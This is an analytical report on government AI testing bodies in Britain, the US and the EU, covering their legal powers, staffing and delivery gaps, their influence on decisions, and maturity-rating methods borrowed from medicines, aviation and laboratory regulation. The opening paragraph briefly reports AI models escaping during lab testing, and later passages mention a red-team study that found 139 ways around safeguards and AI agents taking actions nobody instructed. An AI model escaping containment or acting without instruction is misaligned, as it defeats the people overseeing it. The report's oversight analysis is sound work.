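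The case would also test whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemptions apply, the office would have no power over the most serious incidents of 2026.

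The European Commission prefers regular talks with developers to using its formal powers. It calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and planned to continue or intensify them after August. A lack of fines is therefore weak evidence that the powers are useless, because developers may cooperate in the talks to avoid formal action. But there would also be no fines if the Commission's AI Office were too small or too cautious to act.

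### Buying testers from outside

The Commission is relying partly on contractors to build its testing capacity. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender in six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, links the work directly to the office's powers to monitor companies, evaluate models and request measures.

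*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the contract for the first lot. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, will work with the office for three years on risk scenarios, thresholds and evaluation tools. One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), announced its role in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US centre for similar tests, so the two governments may be buying some of the same expertise. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* describes another contract, for models and tests of wider social risks.

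If all six contracts last three years, €9 million comes to €3 million a year, or €500,000 per lot. The yearly total would pay for roughly ten technical posts, before overhead and computing, at the Institute for Progress's figure of about $350,000 per post. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. These steps prepare the office to use Article 92, but none of them is an evaluation.

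### American bills and Executive Order 14409

A law can make a testing body permanent without giving it powers over developers. The main American bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, takes this approach. It would write the US centre's existing duties into law and raise its budget a little. This would protect the centre from an administration that wanted to close it, but leave it at the lowest level of legal authority. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, FedScoop reports.

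The broader draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would go further by moving the centre out of NIST and having it license and oversee private organisations that audit models, according to Transformer. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so the centre would have only indirect power over developers.

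Most Democrats objected to the draft because it would limit state AI laws, and their objections all but ended its chances in this Congress. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their win may improve the prospects for stronger oversight, but a new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

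Meanwhile, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a separate system. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how Executive Order 14409 works:

1. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
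3. The government asks participating developers to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive them.

Thirty days would be a long testing window, since the UK AISI was still testing GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release. But the order also belongs on the bottom rung, because developers take part voluntarily. It gives the NSA the main role, although CNA reports that the US centre has a part in the framework for pre-deployment testing.

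Mingyan Liu, writing for the federation, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She also objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money. This would take more time and money, but Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and staff.

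The White House may change the arrangement again. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the task force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI, so its recommendations are due around early February 2027.

### A statute for the UK AISI

British proposals have combined permanent status for the institute with power over developers. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, neither change has happened.

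The two parts of Kyle's plan would affect different indicators. Arm's-length status would increase the institute's maturity by making it harder for a minister to close it or alter its findings. Binding agreements would raise it to the third rung, at least for developers that signed them. But a company could refuse to sign, so a law would need to apply to every developer above some threshold.

A British law would also have to reach developers based abroad. The EU does this by regulating any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Britain could do the same, but its smaller market would give it less leverage. This approach might not have given a European tester access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered it only to partners in the United States.

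### Mythos and Fable, April to June 2026

The UK AISI and the US centre both tested Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026, and the decisions that followed show how little influence a test can have.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The New York Times reports that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access. The institute published its findings in six days, and security experts cited them widely.

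The American government was less prepared. The Institute for Progress reports that the White House hastily set up a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have access to Mythos. Transformer reports that the White House removed the US centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Chris Fall succeeded him.

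The administration later imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and Anthropic had to stop its access arrangements. The UK AISI had tested Fable before release, and the US centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked at the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

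Transformer concludes that the centre's tests had little influence, and the evidence for this is fairly good but indirect. The centre tested the model shortly before the decision, which would also fit with the tests having prompted it, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on the model's abilities. An alarming result may have reached the Commerce Department in a classified briefing. But Bessent and Wiles later pushed to restore access, and Transformer's account doesn't mention a new test that changed their minds or include the British findings as a factor.

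The British institute was running Mythos 5 in its own cyber tests by late July, so the controls did not shut it out for long. Transformer says that the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments in June. The centre still published two on Chinese models in July, so the ban may have covered only American models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped.

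### Measuring influence

A finding has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Outsiders can rarely establish that, but they can check whether the finding arrived before the decision and whether there is a better explanation for what happened:

| Decision | Tester | Did the findings come first? | Evidence that they mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | US centre | Apparently | Weak, because accounts point to political rivalry |
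| Developers' repairs to safeguards | UK AISI | Yes | Fairly strong, because developers credit the institute |
| Cabinet committee on AI | UK AISI | Yes | Mixed, because a major cyberattack came the same week |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | None | No test took place | None, because incident reports and the press prompted them |

The British institute's influence comes partly from personal connections. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and, according to Transformer, its interim director had come from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Such influence can disappear when people leave. But the institute's findings still reached Andy Burnham after he replaced Keir Starmer, which is modest evidence that its influence doesn't depend on one prime minister.

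The American government has tried to give the centre similar connections. In about April, according to CNA, Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked two White House officials to help manage it, and a White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. Supporters told the Associated Press this could bring the centre more prominence and money. It could also make the centre less independent, as critics fear. A body whose findings always please the White House might seem very influential because no decision would contradict its findings.

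### Powers without testers and testers without powers

One argument is that legal powers are of little use without testers, because a regulator that can't test a model has to believe what the developer tells it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers make a similar point. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results. The enforcement unit has 36 staff, which is few for this work. A developer with its own large testing team could also challenge a weak evaluation in court.

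Requiring a developer to make changes depends on an evaluation, but other legal powers depend less on testing. Sending a request for information takes lawyers and someone who can judge the answer, and fining a company for refusing access requires no test. Legal powers can also give a government body access to tests that others have run. The European Commission has asked developers how they use outside testers, and Article 91 of the EU AI Act would let it request the resulting reports if it needed them to check compliance. The New York Times reports that the UK AISI doesn't receive information about how developers train the top models, though the institute says it has privileged access to their methods. The Commission can demand much of this information.

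The opposite argument is that a developer or government can ignore a tester without legal powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the centre should be able to do what the UK AISI does. But developers and governments can legally ignore the UK AISI's findings too. The New York Times reports that the UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says developers try to fix the gaps and report back. However, the UK AISI can't delay a launch until they succeed.

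Outsiders could measure how often developers listen if the institute published a repair rate:

repair rate = flaws repaired before release ÷ flaws reported to the developer

If the institute reported 20 flaws and the developer repaired 15 before launch, the repair rate would be 75%. A yearly average across all developers would not reveal which models the institute had tested. The rate could mislead, because a developer might block the exact prompts in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. The institute would therefore need to attack the repaired version again before counting a flaw as fixed. It could also raise its rate by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix.

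### Does voluntary status win cooperation and staff?

Defenders of the British model argue that developers share more with a body that can't punish them, and that researchers would rather join a laboratory than a regulator. The evidence on cooperation partly supports the first claim. The UK AISI gets models with their safeguards switched off and regular contact with engineers, while the EU AI Office is not known to have such deep access. But most of the relevant developers also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, even though the EU AI Act gives the Commission power to fine them. The prospect of enforcement did not stop them from cooperating, and may have encouraged it.

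Voluntary access also failed in September, when the White House reportedly objected and the institute had no legal claim against Anthropic or OpenAI. A legal right to access might not have helped, since the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The dispute would at least have been public, because a regulator has to demand access in writing, with a deadline.

Staffing figures are only weak evidence that voluntary bodies recruit better than enforcement bodies. The British institute, which is voluntary, has more than 100 technical staff, and the EU's enforcement unit has 36 people. But the US centre is also voluntary, and it has about as many staff as the EU unit and a serious recruitment problem. Money is a better explanation for the difference. Pay, location and the chance to test unreleased models probably matter more to researchers than whether the employer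 can issue fines, although no study has compared recruits' reasons.

Using legal powers creates political problems that voluntary bodies mostly avoid. Bloomberg notes that formal EU investigations could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission may therefore hold back even when its staff have a strong case. To judge a body's legal powers, outsiders should look at both the highest rung it holds and the highest it has used. The EU AI Office holds powers up to the sixth rung but has used them only up to the second.

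## Announced capacity compared with delivered capacity

Governments announce far more than legal powers. They promise staff, assign duties and sign agreements with developers, and any of these can lead to less testing than the announcement suggested. The delivery gap is the difference between the capacity a government announces and the capacity that exists. As a share, it is:

delivery gap = 1 − (delivered ÷ announced)

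If a government promises 100 testers and hires 80, the gap is 20%. Since nobody can observe capacity directly, outsiders have to measure the gap through indicators, at each stage where an announcement can fall short:

| Stage | Ratio | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Staff in post ÷ staff promised | Incubator for AI, June 2025 | 46 ÷ 70 = 66% |
| Money | Money spent ÷ money allocated | Incubator for AI, 2024–25 | £5m ÷ £12m = 42% |
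| Duties | Money available ÷ estimated cost of the duties | US centre, 2026 | $10m ÷ $60m = 17% |
| Agreements | Models received before release ÷ models launched | UK AISI, November 2025 to October 2026 | 6 to 9 of 10 launches |
| Results | Results published ÷ tests run | US centre, to July 2026 | 7 ÷ 43 = 16% |

The Incubator for AI is a British government unit that builds software for civil servants. It doesn't test frontier models, but the figures for its promised and actual capacity are both public, which is rare for testing bodies.

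The duties ratio depends on an estimate of what the duties cost. The $60 million figure comes from *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official. With the Institute for Progress's estimate of $84 million, the ratio falls to 12%. Both estimates come from advocates of a larger centre. If the ratio counts duties instead of money, it rises to over 80%, because NIST lists six duties for the centre and at least five have led to something public, such as guidelines, agreements with developers or assessments of Chinese models. This method counts a duty as delivered even if it has led to only a single report.

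Nobody can calculate the agreements ratio for the US centre, because there is no public list of the models it received.

The results ratio is the least certain. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and two more in July bring the total to at least 43. Just Security counts five public reports on Chinese models since January 2025, and two joint reports with the UK AISI in 2024 make seven. That gives a ratio of 16%. But one report may cover several evaluations. The centre's 2025 report on DeepSeek covered seven models, and if each counts as one evaluation, the ratio rises to 30%. A body can also raise its ratio by running fewer tests. The ratio cannot be calculated for the EU AI Office, which is not known to have run any tests.

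A government can also close the gap between announced and delivered capacity by promising less, so a body with a small gap may just have had modest plans. The Incubator for AI fell a third short of its staffing promise and still had more people than the US centre, which had an estimated 33. The ratios therefore show how far to trust an announcement.

### The Incubator for AI

The British government set up the incubator in November 2023, the same month as the UK AISI, and both now belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2024 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised the incubator 70 staff.

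The figures on what followed come from the Financial Times, as relayed in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). The official source behind them is DSIT's reply to a freedom of information request, in which the department explained why the incubator had spent so little. It is less clear where the headcount came from. The calculation has two parts:

1. **Posts.** The incubator had 46 staff at the beginning of June 2025. 46 ÷ 70 = 66%, so the gap was 34%, or 24 posts.
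2. **Money.** It spent £5 million of its £12 million in the financial year to 31 March 2025. 5 ÷ 12 = 42%, so the gap was 58%, or £7 million.

DSIT said the underspending was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment", but vacancies can directly explain only part of it. The incubator spent £3.7 million on salaries, enough for 55 people at the average salary of £67,300. Since it had only 46 staff even after the year ended, the £3.7 million probably includes pensions and employer's taxes. If those add 30%, each person cost about £87,500 and the money paid for about 42 people. Hiring the other 28 would have cost another £2.45 million, roughly a third of the £7 million unspent.

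The department could still be right if the vacant posts were senior and expensive, or if contracts had to wait for someone to manage them. Either way, the two ratios measure different things, and an outsider who saw only the 66% would have thought the incubator was much closer to its plan than it was.

DSIT later said it did not recognise "claims about hiring issues" and that finding the best people takes time. Fudzilla reported that recently advertised posts had attracted nearly 250 applications, so the difficulty was probably finding and appointing suitable candidates. The incubator paid almost twice the civil service median of £35,680, but OpenAI's software engineers start at about $238,000.

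The gap between announced and delivered capacity continued after the hiring. More than 3,100 civil servants had access to Redbox, the incubator's tool for summarising official documents, but by April 2025 only about 2,000 (65%) used it each month. A testing body could have the same problem if it gives other agencies an evaluation tool that few of them run.

None of this shows that the UK AISI has a similar gap. It competes for the same people as the incubator, but it has grown quickly and can pay much more. The incubator example is useful mainly because it shows how to check for a gap. The £66 million a year that the institute reports is an allocation, and someone could use a freedom of information request to the same department to ask how much the institute spent and how many posts were vacant.

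### The US centre in 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the US centre new work. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quotes the instruction to research Chinese frontier models and "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of their censorship and their agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists further tasks, including assessing how widely people use foreign AI and the state of international competition.

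The centre delivered quickly at first. Its 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. The centre then took on more work without an increase in its yearly appropriation. For example, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI.

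The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. ABC News reports that Fall resigned. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director.

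Khanna cites press reports dated 24 April on Burns's removal and 20 July on Fall's departure. If Fall took over at once, the centre had a permanent director for about 87 (44%) of the 198 days between 24 April and 8 November, when ABC News reported that the post was still vacant. The acting director also ran the rest of NIST.

In May, the Commerce Department took down the centre's announcement of its new agreements with three developers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says White House officials wanted the notice removed while they completed an executive order on testing. The removal made the agreements harder for outsiders to find, but it doesn't show that the centre received fewer models, since no source reports that the agreements ended.

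In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. By October the centre had its present name. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had asked both in about April to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. They may have been describing the same arrangement more loosely.

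### Dating the halt in public reports

The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing while the administration implemented an order signed the previous week. The reprint is undated, but *Κυβέρνηση Τραμπ* (2026), an account of the same report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, appeared on 11 June and also places the signing in the previous week. The president therefore signed the order between 1 and 7 June, and the officials instructed the centre between then and 11 June.

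But the centre published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, with the UK AISI, one of Kimi K3 on 23 July. There are three plausible explanations:

- **The halt covered only American models.** Both assessments were of Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan specifically tells the centre to write about. However, the Wall Street Journal describes a halt to model assessments in general.
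- **The halt had ended.** Officials presented it as temporary. But Khanna was still asking in August why the administration had blocked the reports, and the Associated Press described the centre in November as having stopped publishing.
- **The British made publication unavoidable.** The UK AISI could have published its Kimi K3 results on its own. This can't explain GLM-5.2, which the centre assessed separately.

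A halt limited to American models fits the dates best. It would also suit the administration, since a report on a Chinese model doesn't embarrass an American company. Lutnick used the 2025 DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates". The GLM-5.2 assessment was less flattering to American AI, because it rated the model as good at hacking as an American model only four months older. So the centre could apparently still publish unwelcome news about Chinese models.

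Even these reports may have left out part of the centre's work. Khanna mainly complains that the centre's latest evaluations no longer include results on propaganda and censorship, the one subject the Action Plan tells it to publish on. The published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security but doesn't mention the party's narratives, which had their own heading in the 2025 DeepSeek findings. The words "as appropriate" allow the centre to leave them out. Someone who only counted reports would conclude that the centre had met its duty, even though the reports had become narrower.

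The centre has published no known assessment of a new model since Kimi K3. NIST's list of AI notices has none, but this is only weak evidence because the list also omits the assessment of GLM-5.2. On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It recommends ten voluntary practices, from monitoring AI agents to notifying the government, for organisations whose agents take serious actions that nobody instructed. The Associated Press's phrase "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, because the centre still publishes guidance.

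### Evidence that the centre kept testing

Several sources suggest the centre continued to test models after June. The Wall Street Journal's sources said it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer the same. The centre finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, about a month after the halt. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the October guidance draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests on frontier models.

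OpenAI has also defended the centre. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing, and the company asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI has seen the centre's work from the inside, so its opinion carries some weight, but it also has an interest in who does the testing. The new order gives security agencies more influence, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might fear delays if those agencies judged a model risky. A developer could reasonably prefer a civilian tester it already knows.

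These sources don't report how many models the centre has tested since June or how thorough the tests were. They show only that the centre hasn't closed, and they would be just as consistent with a drop from ten thorough tests a year to two light ones.

Critics fear that the centre's closeness to the White House will mute its findings, while others think it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The second view is reasonable, because the centre has had little influence on decisions and officials who work beside the president may be harder to ignore. If that view is right, the extra money should appear in a future appropriation. The president's request for a larger 2027 budget isn't evidence for it, because the administration prepared the request before these arrangements began.

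Closeness could also give the centre enough money for its duties but reduce the share of its tests that it publishes. The analysts who spoke to the Wall Street Journal think the centre is unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public if security agencies gain more control. It might then run more tests than ever and publish almost none of them. Cairncross is central to both possibilities, since he helped to order the halt and, by Reuters' account, is one of the two officials to whom the transferred staff will report.

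### Seven other national institutes

Outside the three main bodies, announcements are easier to find than tests. The table compares them for seven countries, and its last column is a minimum, since some institutes may have tested models without publishing anything in English:

| Country | Announced | Documented testing |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | An institute, February 2024 | Joint exercise on AI agents, July 2025 |
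| Singapore | An institute based on an existing university centre, May 2024 | First joint exercise, November 2024 |
| Canada | An institute with C$50m over five years, November 2024 | Joint exercise on AI agents, July 2025 |
| Korea | An institute inside a state research laboratory, November 2024 | Joint exercise on AI agents, July 2025 |
| France | An institute linking existing public agencies, January 2025 | Membership of the international network, which is not itself a test |
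| India | An institute linking universities and research centres, January 2025 | None through the international network, which India has not joined |
| Australia | An institute, November 2025 | Joint exercise on AI agents, July 2025, before the institute existed |

The joint exercises are the strongest evidence in the table, but they show little about what any one country can do alone. The table contains no evaluation of a named frontier model that one of these institutes carried out by itself, whereas the British and American bodies both did this in their first years.

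India's blank record calls for more caution because an Indian body could test models without appearing in the network's reports. The United States and nine other governments share methods through the network, and Just Security lists India among the governments with evaluation bodies outside it, alongside Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

Some of these institutes are also hard to compare with their announcements because governments built them from existing organisations. France and India each linked existing institutions, and Singapore gave the role to a centre that was already running. Such an institute can claim on the day of its announcement that it is fully staffed and has delivered all its promised capacity, without adding any testers. A better measure is the number of people who now spend their time on testing and did not do so before.

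Guidance can also be mistaken for evidence of testing. Japan AISI has published a guide to responding to AI incidents, which assumes that incidents will happen whatever precautions an organisation takes. It proposes judging AI systems by whether their operators can monitor and contain them. The guide is useful, but an institute can write one like it without running a model, so counting publications would credit Japan with capacity that the guide doesn't demonstrate. The US centre's October guidance raises the same problem, though it reportedly draws on real tests.

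### When secrecy makes a body look weaker than it is

A testing body that keeps its results confidential can look inactive. The Just Security essay, whose author saw this from inside the government, reports that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. During those months, an outsider would have wrongly concluded that the centre was slow.

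The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a similar case elsewhere in NIST. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the change of government was probably not the only cause.

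Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone commit a crime. ABC News contrasts the centre with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars and shares the data with the public, but crash data doesn't carry that risk. A results ratio below 100% is therefore normal for a body that tests dangerous abilities. The ratio becomes worrying when it falls suddenly or when the missing results are all on one subject.

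How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on what the body was allowed to publish. If the June halt covers every model, both a busy centre and an idle one would publish nothing, and the silence since July is no evidence either way. If it covers only American models, the centre could still have reported on Chinese ones, so the silence counts for something. A rough calculation shows how much. If reports come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is:

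P(no reports) = e^(−r × t)

The centre published five reports on Chinese models in the 19 months to July 2026, or 0.26 a month. About 3.5 months passed between the Kimi K3 report and the Associated Press's article of 8 November. If reports come out at random at an average rate of r a month, the chance of none in t months is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At 0.26 a month, that chance is about 39%, so a gap that long would not be unusual. But three of the five reports came out between April and July 2026, a rate of 0.75 a month. At that rate, the chance is only about 7%, which would suggest that something had changed. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that no Chinese developer released a model worth assessing in that time.

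Outsiders can separate secret work from missing work by looking at what secrecy doesn't hide:

| Evidence | A body working in secret | A body that isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spends its budget on staff and computing | Leaves much of it unspent |
| Posts | Keeps them filled | Has many vacancies |
| Developers | Describe tests it ran or flaws it found | Have nothing specific to describe |
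| Older results | Appear later, with dates that show when the testing took place | Never appear |
| Overseers with security clearance | Can confirm how many tests took place | Find few or none |

Tests use staff time and computing whether or not anyone publishes the results, so the figures in the first two rows are the hardest to fake. A testing body with a third of its posts empty, like the Incubator for AI, can't cite confidentiality to explain the vacancies. Spending still doesn't prove that testing took place, because the staff may be doing other work.

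The US centre's record is mixed. OpenAI vouches for its work, and the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that it could still complete a full evaluation in July. But staff have left, it has no permanent director, and some system cards do not credit it with finding any vulnerabilities. The centre most likely still tests models but has lost some capacity and communicates less publicly. The extent of both changes is unknown, and figures on spending and vacancies would do more to establish it than another anonymous source.

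Overseers could establish how much testing the centre does without revealing any results. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the removals, the missing agreements page and the blocked reports by 1 September, but he did not ask how many models the centre had tested. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could publish the number of tests begun, tests finished and results released each year. For DeepSeek-R1, those numbers would have shown a finished test and an unpublished result, and Congress could have directed its questions at the department's leaders instead of the testers.

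## Combining indicators into a maturity rating

An outside assessor with every indicator still has to decide how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. For example, the UK AISI leads on staff, while the EU AI Office leads on legal powers. Assessors of medicines regulators, aviation authorities and laboratories have long had to turn mixed evidence like this into an overall judgement. Their methods differ mainly in how much a body's weakest area counts.

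### Medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which covers the regulatory system as a whole and eight functions, such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and testing samples. Assessors score 268 sub-indicators, each tied to one of four maturity levels. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the system partially performs its essential functions. At level 3, it is stable and works well, and at level 4 it also performs at an advanced level and continuously improves.

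One level 2 sub-indicator is the regulator's independence from the companies it regulates. WHO (2023) tells assessors to check it against organisation charts and the documents that define each institution's job. They then choose one of four scores:

| Score | What the evidence shows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Not implemented | Nothing | 0 |
| Ongoing implementation | Some steps towards it | 0.25 |
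| Partially implemented | Full implementation, but only recently | 0.75 |
| Implemented | Full implementation, consistently over time | 1 |

A regulator that adopted a good procedure last month can't get full marks for it until staff have followed it long enough to leave a record. Having followed good procedures for that long is close to what maturity means for an AI testing body.

To reach level 3 in a function, a regulator must fully implement every sub-indicator at levels 1 and 2 and 90% of those at level 3. The remaining level 3 sub-indicators must at least be under way. For the system as a whole, this means all 11 sub-indicators at levels 1 and 2 and 25 of the 27 at level 3. The overall rating is the lowest level in any function, so a regulator at level 4 in everything except laboratory testing, where it is at level 2, is rated level 2 overall.

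The assessment starts with the regulator's own opinion and ends with WHO's:

1. The regulator scores itself and uploads its evidence.
2. WHO checks the scores against the evidence and asks for corrections.
3. A team of WHO staff and outside experts, drawn from other countries' regulators, reviews documents and interviews staff.
4. The team agrees on its scores and discusses them with the regulator. If they can't reach a consensus, WHO's score stands.

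WHO's assessment in Singapore took ten days. It made the country's regulator the first in the world to reach level 4, in February 2022, according to *From benchmarking to global leadership*. WHO also reassesses regulators. SAHPRA (2026), the South African regulator, announced in August that it had kept the level 3 rating for vaccines that it first reached in 2022.

There is little evidence that a higher maturity level leads to better decisions about medicines. *Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 studies and concluded that evidence of benefits "remained underreported". Regulators at the same level can also differ widely. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compared six African regulators at level 3 and found between 1.76 and 30 staff per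 million people. Nigeria and Zimbabwe both hold level 3 for medicines, but Nigeria aims to decide on a new medicine within 120 working days and Zimbabwe within 480 calendar days, or about 343 working days. These are targets, not measured times, and a slower decision may be a more careful one, but the level doesn't show how fast a regulator works.

WHO doesn't treat a maturity level as proof of performance. In a policy it has since revised, WHO (2021) set out an additional evaluation for regulators that have reached level 3 and want other countries to rely on their decisions. The evaluation covers what the regulator produces and how consistently it follows international standards. A regulator can pass for only some functions or types of product.

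### Aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, gives each country a percentage instead of a level. Its auditors work through up to 790 questions about how the state oversees airlines, airports, pilots and accident investigations. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula:

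effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and auditors find 480 satisfactory, it scores 68.6%, close to the global average of 68.67% at the end of 2024. A state that can't produce enough evidence gets a finding, which lowers its score until ICAO verifies that the problem has been corrected. Auditors can check some corrections remotely, mainly those to laws, policies and procedures.

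ICAO gives each question the same weight, so a country can make up for weak inspections with good paperwork. Countries averaged 78.3% on aviation legislation in 2024 but only 57.1% on resolving the safety problems they had identified, which suggests that many do. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for "priority" questions, and warns that a low score on these can indicate a higher risk of serious safety failings.

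The choice of questions also affects what the score measures. A group of experts who reviewed the programme for ICAO found questions unrelated to safety oversight, and warned that the score would come to reflect other abilities.

Scores often fall between audits. Among countries that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 results rose, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 fell, by 15.3 points. Some of the falls may come from changes in the questions rather than worse oversight. Either way, a rating several years old is a poor guide to the current one.

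ICAO presents a chart as evidence of the programme's effect. It shows that fatal accidents since 1999, when the audits began, have stayed below the number ICAO projects from traffic growth and the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. The chart covers the whole world, so it can't show whether countries with high scores have fewer accidents than those with low scores. Testing whether scores predict accidents would require comparing each country's score with its later accident rate, over many years because fatal accidents are rare.

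### Laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors who know the laboratory's field. They examine its methods, staff training records and estimates of measurement error, and watch staff carry out tests. They don't give a score, but the laboratory must correct any failings before it is accredited. Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to measure lead in paint.

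The standard also expects laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and calculates a z-score for each:

z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. This is the only one of the three rating systems that routinely checks whether the body gets the right answer.

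AI testing bodies could use z-scores to compare their results. Suppose ten of them run 100 tasks on the same version of a model with the same settings, and the agreed success rate is 50%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about five percentage points. A body that reported 62% would have a z-score of 2.4, which is questionable. One that reported 66% would have a z-score of 3.2 and would need to look for a fault.

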